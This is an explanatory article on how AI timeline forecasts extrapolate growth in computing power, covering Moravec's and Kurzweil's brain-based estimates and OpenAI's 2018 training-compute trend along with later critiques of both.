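# How much AI forecasts have depended on a single hardware trend

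## How a hardware trend becomes a forecast date

An AI forecast, or AI timeline, is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will match human abilities. Engineers, futurists and research organisations have published such estimates since the 1970s, with dates ranging from years already past to the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters define what they are predicting in different ways. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people. Transformative AI means AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

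Some forecasters poll experts, some weigh arguments and trust their judgement, and some extend the revenue of AI companies until it rivals the world economy. Many of the best-known forecasts start from computing power instead, and they share one argument. The forecaster estimates how much computation human-level AI would need, then extends the past growth of available computation to find the year when it reaches that amount. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of one such forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the last step "a matter of simple division".

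The approach is attractive because nobody has agreed on a unit of intelligence, whereas engineers have recorded the speed and price of computers for decades and found fairly regular improvement. It also makes the strong assumption that once someone can pay for enough computation, the AI will probably follow. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, states this as "computing power is the bottleneck." But developers also need researchers, experiments and some way to give a system a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter, and a shortage of any of these could delay the AI after the computation has become affordable. Or someone could find a much more efficient method that needs less computation than the forecast assumed.

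### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Forecasters measure total computation in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. "Compute" means the amount of computation that someone uses or has available.

Developers train a modern AI model by running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting its internal settings in response to its errors. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The chip in the example above would need roughly three years to do that, so developers run thousands of chips side by side.

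Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters have often used it as a stand-in for price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Transistor counts and price-performance have tended to rise together, but chip designers can raise speed without adding transistors, and manufacturers can charge more for a better chip.

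Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, thanks to better algorithms or better data. Many writers call all of it "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, considers that name a misnomer because much of the gain may come from data. Epoch explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so the same capability takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. This assumes the gain is the same at every scale, but some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

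Effective compute needs a base year. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is much easier to meet than one of 10^30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. A forecaster who takes the requirement from one base year and the starting point from another will count some software progress twice or leave it out.

### The crossing date

Suppose available compute is C today and grows by a factor G each year. After t years it is C × G^t. Setting this equal to the requirement R and taking logarithms gives the number of years until the lines meet:

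years to arrival = log10(R / C) ÷ log10(G)

The top of the fraction is the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The bottom is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. Tom Davidson put the same division into words in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where takeoff time is roughly distance over average speed, with distance in effective compute. (Davidson was timing the passage from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do nearly all of them, but the arithmetic is the same.)

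If the required training compute is 10^29 FLOP and the largest training run used 10^23, the gap is a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude. If compute grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in 6 years. If it grows fourfold a year, it gains about 0.6 orders of magnitude each year, and the gap closes in about 10 years.

Suppose the forecaster has the requirement wrong by a factor of ten, and it is really 10^30. The date moves by 1 year if growth is tenfold a year and by about 1.7 years if it is fourfold, whether the original gap was three orders of magnitude or twelve. But an error in the growth rate accumulates every year until the trend reaches the requirement, so confusing the two rates shifts the date by about eight months for every order of magnitude still to cross.

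| Gap to close | At 10× a year | At 4× a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders (a thousandfold) | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 6 orders (a millionfold) | 6 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 12 orders (a trillionfold) | 12 years | 20 years | 8 years |

If the gap is six orders of magnitude, assuming 4× growth when the truth is 10× causes as large an error as getting the growth right at 4× and the requirement wrong by a factor of about 250. If the gap is twelve orders, the equivalent error in the requirement is a factor of about 60,000. The gap in researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was about twelve orders, and Alexander points out that shifting the requirement between its more plausible values mattered little compared with the rate of software progress.

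The amount of computation required still matters. Epoch AI, summarising Cotra's method, describes projecting supply as extending three existing trends (algorithms, the price of computation and willingness to spend) and calls estimating the requirement "significantly trickier". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's possible requirements spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Even at tenfold growth a year, a range that wide covers more than two decades of possible dates. The growth rate affects the forecast more than the requirement does only when the forecaster can estimate the requirement to within a few orders of magnitude.

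Real trends also bend, and then a single division will not do. Epoch AI handled this in an interactive model from 2023 that checks the crossing year by year. Transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year for which

A × I × F > T

where A is the accumulated gain from algorithms, I the money that goes into the largest training run, F the FLOP that a dollar buys, and T the requirement. The product I × F is what Epoch calls physical FLOP, and multiplying by A turns it into effective FLOP. The model puts ceilings on the inputs. Spending on one run, for instance, cannot pass a fixed share of world output, which Epoch guessed to lie between 0.0137% and 1.46%, and growth slows as spending nears the limit. For T, Epoch extended the known relation between training compute and a language model's errors to the point where an expert would struggle to tell the model's scientific writing from a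 person's over the length of a paper.

Since these inputs are uncertain, the program draws a value for each at random, simulates the years ahead, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which the inequality holds by a given year is the probability for that year. With Epoch's default settings, the result was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median was 2029, but the middle 80% of outcomes stretched from 2025 to 2084. The long tail is to be expected, because when spending and algorithmic progress reach their ceilings before the inequality holds, closing the remaining gap takes decades. In 9% of runs, the inequality still did not hold by 2100. Epoch offered these numbers as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation gives, not as its considered view.

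### What the growth consists of

The supply line looks like a single trend, but several quantities multiply together to make it:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × length of the training run

effective compute = training compute × accumulated software gain

The units in the first line work out, since dollars times FLOP/s per dollar times seconds gives FLOP. "Spending" here must mean the price of the machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9× a year from 2019 to 2025. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs rose faster, at 2.4× a year since 2016. The figures differ partly because Cottier and colleagues included staff and charged each run for its share of the hardware's working life, so a longer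 run on the same machine costs more. Multiplying their 2.4× by the growth in run length therefore counts that growth twice.

Orders of magnitude make each driver's contribution easy to see, because they add where factors multiply. The table lists the 1.9× for spending and three rates that Epoch AI used to estimate how long training runs can usefully become.

| Driver | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
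|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.9× | 0.28 |
| Price-performance | 1.35× | 0.13 |
| Length of training run | 1.4× | 0.15 |
| Software progress | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | about 10.8× | 1.03 |

Software is the largest entry and the least certain, since Epoch's range in that estimate is 2× to 6× a year and other estimates go well beyond that. Price-performance, the driver most like Moore's law, is the smallest.

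*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that training compute for language models grew by seven orders of magnitude over ten years, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 22,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed more than a third of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

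Training compute is less of a hardware trend than it appears. Epoch AI also split its growth since 2018 by the chips that developers used, and found that the speed of each chip rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training 1.53×. In logarithms, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, longer runs for about a third and larger numbers of chips for the remaining 40% or so. Most of the growth therefore comes from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. This part of the growth can outpace improvements in chips, as it has since 2020, but it can also stop. Epoch calculated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that on current trends developers would reach that length around 2027.

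### Two tests for a forecast

Forecasters calculate the date by division, so anyone can redo a published forecast with different numbers.

Replacing a forecast's assumed growth rate with the observed one separates errors in the rate from errors in the estimated compute requirement. A forecaster who relied on Moore's law, with one doubling every two years, would expect compute to grow by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and a millionfold gap to take 40 years to close. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026. At that pace, the same gap closes in under 9 years. The 31-year difference comes entirely from the growth rate, since the requirement is the same in both cases.

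A forecast that rests on price-performance alone gives no date if hardware stops improving, because the growth rate falls to zero and the gap never closes. With the four drivers in the table above, freezing price-performance lowers the yearly gain from 1.03 orders of magnitude to 0.90, and the million-fold gap closes in 6.7 years instead of 5.8. If run length also stopped growing, closing the gap would take about 8 years.

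That calculation assumes that the other drivers would continue unchanged, but they might not. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so slower progress in chips could also slow progress in software. Companies might spend less once a dollar stopped buying more compute each year, or they might spend more to compensate. Runs could even get longer, because the nine-month limit depends partly on the advantage of waiting for better hardware, which would shrink. The delay of about ten months is therefore a first approximation, and a better estimate would need to account for how the drivers affect one another.

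Forecasters have changed which trend they extend. Early on, they reasoned from transistor counts to operations per second or per dollar. The AI Futures Project traces the brain-based version of this argument to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train a human-level system and converted expected algorithmic gains into equivalent compute, which is how effective compute entered the forecasts. Since 2025 the AI Futures Project and others have extended a measure of capability called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR publishes the most widely used series. In these forecasts, the requirement is a task length, perhaps a month or a year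 of skilled work, and the growth rate is the number of doublings per year.

A time-horizon curve combines the effects of chips, spending, data and algorithms, which makes it much harder to work out what would happen if one of them stalled. The forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, by contrast, relied on little more than an estimate of the brain's speed and the rate at which computers were improving.

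## Matching the brain's processing power: Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing programs to steer a vehicle by television camera. They ran on a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which could take several minutes to process a single picture. He concluded that the machine was far too slow and tried to measure by how much. Between 1976 and 1999 he used that measurement to make a series of forecasts of when computers would match the brain. Around the turn of the century, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to arrive at dates in the late 2020s.

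### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, started with human vision. He assumed that the eye delivers about ten images a second, each of a million points, and that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A carefully hand-written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system was about 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec cut this ratio to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

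He then separately estimated the processing power of the whole nervous system. If 40 billion neurons can each switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, the brain can generate 4 × 10^13 bits a second, compared with less than 10^7 for the PDP-10. Moravec called the difference about a millionfold. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), so a machine would need to perform about 10^12 operations a second to match the brain.

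Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted the conclusion. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that even a billion times the processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas of the day, and that existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. He also proposed slow-motion machine vision as a test, since someone should have been able to demonstrate it if only speed were missing. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

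Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described how slow machines held back research. He often had to process tens of images, which took hours, to find out whether a change to his program had helped, and many promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower. So researchers may need fast machines to discover the right program, even if a slow machine could eventually run it. This is a good reason to want more computing power, but it doesn't explain why the research should succeed when computers reach the speed of a brain.

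Moravec later replaced these estimates with one that used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in full. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

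1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. That is only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, too few to simulate a real one, but Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of thousands of neurons do together.

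Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina to the brain changed his estimate by a factor of ten. In *Mind Children* (1988), he started from the same 10^9 for the retina but arrived at 10^13 for the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained that he had first scaled by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

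Other scientists challenged the 1998 figure in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the economist Robin Hanson opened. Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He made a rough estimate that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, assuming that the cortex contains about 10^8 columns of cells with 10^14 links between them and that each link carries 100 signals a second. Sandberg also counted neurons and estimated that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. He took this to mean that Moravec's estimate was too low, but it implies 10^12 to 10^13 operations a second, which is even lower than Moravec's estimate.

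Moravec replied that counting signals measures the brain's activity rather than the results that matter. His method does measure results, because a program that matches the retina's output has matched its useful work, whatever goes on inside the neurons. But nobody had a program that matched the output of any other part of the brain, so his extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain remained a guess.

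The published estimates therefore ran from 10^12 to 10^16. That range makes the date uncertain by about 13 years if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, and by about 27 years if it doubles every two years.

### Whether AI keeps pace with computers

An estimate of the brain's processing power can predict when AI will arrive only if AI improves as computers get faster. Moravec supported this assumption with a series of vision tasks. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track complicated patches of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text showed a similar pattern. Good ones appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, and ones that learned unusual typefaces from examples came after computers passed 100 MIPS.

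Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers grew 100,000-fold, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because spending on each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he traced the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. In the 1990s budgets had little further to fall, and the computing power available to each program rose to several hundred MIPS by 1998. During that decade, programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

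Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent their best machines to it for publicity. The rating of the top chess programs climbed from 800 in 1956 to above 2,700 in 1997, while the number of positions they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so he took the match as support for his estimate.

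The rise in chess ratings is good evidence that more computing helps. Deep Blue's estimated fraction of a brain is much weaker evidence for the brain's processing power, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. With Sandberg's figure of 10^16, Deep Blue would have had about 1/3,000 of a brain, which implies that Kasparov's brain was 1/3,000 efficient at chess. That sounds about as plausible as the original fraction, since human brains did not evolve to play the game.

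Hanson doubted the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they believed a lack of computing power held those fields back. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning the number of facts a program contained. If they were right, progress in vision and chess was weak evidence about AI as a whole. Moravec conceded part of this when he replied that human intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge." Włodzisław Duch, a physicist working on neural networks, added a counterexample. Japan's fifth-generation computer project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but not much had come of the project.

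Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, the field did not dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model that assumed 1,000 researchers with computers of 100 MIPS each, a requirement of 100 million MIPS, and a cost of computing that halves every year. AI then arrives in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers to double everyone else's computing saves one year, and keeping only ten, each with a $10 million machine, saves six. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years. In his model, a large budget saves little time because prices fall so fast. He told another commentator that he would rather go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" than campaign for a crash programme.

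### The dates Moravec gave

In 1976 Moravec expected hardware that could match the brain within ten years. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine "somewhat less powerful" than a PDP-10, so the million machines needed to match the brain would cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec predicted a hundredfold drop over the next five years, as cheap processors spread into cars and washing machines, and a further tenfold drop in the five after that. A million dollars would buy the equivalent of a brain by about 1986. In the 1978 version he wrote that this would provide a means of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade."

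The forecast was about 18 years too early on hardware alone. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. That is around 1.7 × 10^12 per million dollars, a little more than the power of the million PDP-10s in the 1976 essay. Moravec's assumed growth rate was far too high. He expected a thousandfold gain in a decade, which means doubling every year, but he later found that computing power for a given price had doubled only every two years from the war until 1980. At that pace a thousandfold gain takes 20 years. His starting price was also too low. He put 1 MIPS at $1,000 in a cheap personal computer in 1990, about what he had thought it cost in 1976.

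Moravec had also assumed that someone would fund the work. In the mid-1970s he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and by the end of the decade one on the scale of the nuclear weapons laboratories, lasting about 20 years. By the mid-1980s, he recalled, even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, and he decided to make the argument more carefully in a book.

That book was *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote there that, if prices kept falling at the same pace, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach 10^13 operations a second, enough for a humanlike machine, before 2010. A personal computer costing $1,000 would get there by 2030. (His recollection in 2004 was slightly different, with a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030.)

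Readers disagree about whether Moravec also predicted human-level AI, and for when. The AI Futures Project lists him as having predicted AGI for 2010, with a note specifying 2010 on supercomputers and 2030 on personal computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which criticizes dates derived from the brain, opens with an invented dialogue in which Moravec expects strong AI in about 2010. However, Moravec's sentence mentioning 2010 is a conditional claim about hardware.

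The evidence for a later date is stronger. The relevant section of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and the book's description gives the same forty years. According to Kirkus Reviews, he also wrote that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. In his 1998 paper, he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. On this view, there was no reason to expect human-level AI as soon as the first supercomputer was fast enough.

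Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, predicted human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. The 2040 date is a postponement of 30 years from 2010, but of only 12 years from 2028 and two years from 2038, by which he had expected intelligent robots to be common. In his 1995 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec also expected robots to surpass people in about fifty years. His dates for finished robots thus stayed close to 2040 from 1988 onwards, apart from the passing remark about 2020. His 1998 paper put the hardware in home computers before 2030, so the 2040 date left roughly ten years for everything besides the hardware.

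### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, proposed a theory to explain the price curve. His law of accelerating returns holds that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so improvement speeds up. His main evidence was the growth in the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moravec had drawn a similar graph from the prices of 150 machines. It also bent upwards, with doubling times that shrank from two years before 1980 to 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s.

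In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this around 2020 and AI to reach human level in 2029. He allowed the years in between for developing software, much of which he expected researchers to obtain by studying how the brain works. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the requirement to about 10^16, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the 2029 date.

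Since 2001, Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AGI by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project. The distribution on his blog at the end of 2011 was log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards later years, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. The median of such a curve falls between the peak and the mean, so his odds for 2028 were slightly better than even.

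Legg has said that he formed his view after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially for decades. His agreement with Kurzweil is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Moravec and Kurzweil agreed on a price curve for computing but not on the brain's processing power, which Kurzweil put 200 times higher. At the yearly doubling of the 1990s, that difference would delay human-level AI by about eight years, yet Kurzweil's date was 11 years earlier than Moravec's.

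### What happened to the price of computing

When Moravec published his 1998 paper, engineers were warning that progress in chips might end within a decade. He pointed out that others had said the same in the mid-1970s, before chip progress sped up. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," he wrote. He expected manufacturers to extend existing methods for another ten years and then turn to devices that exploit quantum interference between electrons.

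The warning about heat proved right. Until about 2005 chip makers benefited from Dennard scaling, in which voltage could fall in proportion as transistors shrank, so a chip could run faster without getting hotter. Then voltages could not fall further, because small transistors leak current even when switched off. Clock speeds had risen about a hundredfold since 1990, but they stopped at 3 to 4 billion cycles a second, and the fastest desktop processors today reach only about 6 billion. Transistors also shrank more slowly. Intel, which had doubled their density about every two years, admitted in 2015 that the interval had grown to around two and a half.

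Price-performance kept rising because designers put thousands of simple processors on a chip instead of trying to make one processor faster. Graphics chips already worked this way, and they suit neural networks because training consists mostly of the same arithmetic repeated over large tables of numbers. Most other programs benefit much less. Moravec found this in 1992, when he spent a sabbatical adapting his robot program to a machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, twice the speed of his desktop computer.

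That experience made him sceptical of specialised hardware. In the peer commentary, the engineer Dan Clemmensen suggested that chips with reprogrammable circuits might give a desktop machine Deep Blue's power for less than $6,000. Moravec answered that the advantage of special hardware tends to be short-lived. In AI that advantage has lasted, and his trend line held up because of specialised chips.

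Judged by the speed of graphics cards, the forecasts from 1988 onwards were right or slightly cautious. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which cost $699 in 2017, could reach 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the $1,000 machine forecast in *Mind Children* arrived about 13 years early. The RTX 5090 reached 10^14 FLOP/s in 2025 for $1,999. That is less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars, which is worth over $2,200 now according to *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026).

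| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 | $1 million | 1986 | about 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | home computer | before 2030 | 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | not yet |

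The table overstates the hardware by Moravec's standards in two ways. It lists peak speeds for parallel arithmetic, whereas Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer. He also expected a brain to need a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, or 10^14 bytes, and noted that computers had kept to roughly that ratio throughout their history. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, about one three-thousandth of what Moravec expected a brain to need.

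Personal computers delivered about 100 MIPS in 1997, so reaching 10^14 operations a second in 2025 took a millionfold increase in 28 years, or a doubling every 17 months. If speed had kept doubling every year, as Moravec saw it do in the 1990s, personal computers would have reached that level in 2017. At the older two-year pace, they would have reached it in about 2037. Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" was late enough to allow for the slowdown, but Kurzweil's larger requirement was not met on schedule. In 2020, $1,000 spent on graphics cards bought about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 500 times less than he had projected.

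More recently, Epoch AI found that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If growth continues at the average rate, a $1,000 computer will reach Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 around 2040, about a decade after the date he gave for human-level AI.

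### How well the forecasts have aged

The AI Futures Project considers this method's record surprisingly good and thinks that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did better than their contemporaries probably would have. The comparison has some support, since Moravec reported in 1998 that many long-standing AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) summarises an interview in which Moravec said that AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer.

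But the favourable verdict applies only to the later forecasts. Moravec used the same method in 1976 and 1978, with similar confidence, and predicted the 1980s. The forecasts for 2028, 2029 and 2040 also cannot be checked yet. If Moravec meant 2010 for human-level AI, as the AI Futures Project interprets him, he was wrong by more than 15 years, and his record looks good only compared with people who expected it to take centuries.

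A more serious objection is that the hardware arrived long before the capability. Several supercomputers passed 10^13 operations a second in the early 2000s, and for years afterwards nobody could make one hold a conversation. Moravec had an answer, because he had predicted that their owners would use them for physics. But he also expected the decisive computer to be a cheap one, on an ordinary researcher's desk or inside a robot, whereas the systems that made AI famous came from companies that spent enormous sums on it. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the site has around 15 million times the processing power that Moravec attributed to a brain.

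According to Huxiu, he also wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people wrote for particular functions, and did not foresee that neural networks would learn their abilities from data or so soon pass the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to be mistaken for a human.

The forecasts relied on operations per second, which describe what a finished mind needs to run, but training one takes far more computation. A single RTX 5090 running at full speed for nine months performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 3.1 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. So the arrival of the $1,000 machine in 2025 did not make recent AI possible, and it is at least partly luck that 2025 is close to the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave. The record does support extending price-performance trends over several decades, provided that the forecaster starts from the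 right price and does not assume the fastest recent growth will last.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec imagined that factories would train robot minds on large computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside the robot, and then copy the result into every unit they sold. If the robot needs 10^14 operations a second, the factory computer would run at 10^17, and a year of training would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. Moravec never calculated that total or predicted when it would be feasible.

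## OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute

Moravec and Kurzweil had followed the price of computing, which determines what machine an ordinary person can afford. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI instead counted the operations used to train well-known AI systems. Their *AI and compute* (2018) argued that the compute used to train a single model was more important than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

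Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser that popularised deep learning, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 programs for Go and other board games. They picked well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Where a paper described the network fully, they counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five and a half days, the chip-based method gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP and the direct count gives 4.7 × 10^17. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

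OpenAI's 2018 post reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year, rising more than 300,000-fold in total. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise. The first version of the post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and took Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), so some replies to it use the 3.5-month figure. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

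"AI and Compute" gave no date for human-level AI. It said it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but that past trends could not show how long it would last. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI saw room for several more years of growth. It also said that important work often needs little compute. OpenAI estimated that training the original 2017 transformer, the design that most large language models now use, took about 1/20,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

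Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware, and he used the trend to argue that AGI might be near.

### Chips and budgets

Amodei and Hernandez attributed part of the growth to faster chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems they plotted used one to eight chips. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, each about five times as fast. After that, researchers learned to split training across many more chips, for example by processing huge batches of examples before each adjustment to the model.

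*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a post for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, puts the fall in the price of computing at tenfold every 4 years over the long run and tenfold every 12 years more recently. At those rates, a dollar came to buy between 3 and 19 times as much computing in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Cheaper computing therefore explains between 0.4 and 1.3 of the about 5.5 orders of magnitude in the 300,000-fold rise, or less than a quarter. Spending on a single run must have risen at least 16,000-fold to supply the rest.

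The proportions have barely changed. The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of training them has grown 3.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute. The 2018 trend, which looked like a faster Moore's law, was therefore mostly a trend in spending. It could continue only while companies were willing to multiply their budgets every year.

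### Replies on cost

Carey calculated how long budgets could sustain the trend. If compute grows tenfold a year and its price falls at the rates above, the cost of the largest experiment grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The largest technology companies had research budgets of about $20 billion, which the trend would exhaust in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could perhaps spend 1% of national output, or $200 billion, which would sustain the trend for five or six years. Even if new hardware made compute 1,000 times cheaper than expected, the trend would last only three or four years longer. Carey concluded that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and might stop sooner if AI turned out to be less useful than investors hoped.

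In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel questioned what the trend implied about progress even while it lasted. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each increase had produced less progress, and the growth was less sustainable, than they had thought. People in other fields, such as drug development, treat rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign. Garfinkel allowed one exception. If human-level AI needs some fixed amount of compute, and reaching that amount is nearly sufficient, then faster growth does mean it will arrive sooner. But he thought it very difficult to make a compelling case for every step of that argument.

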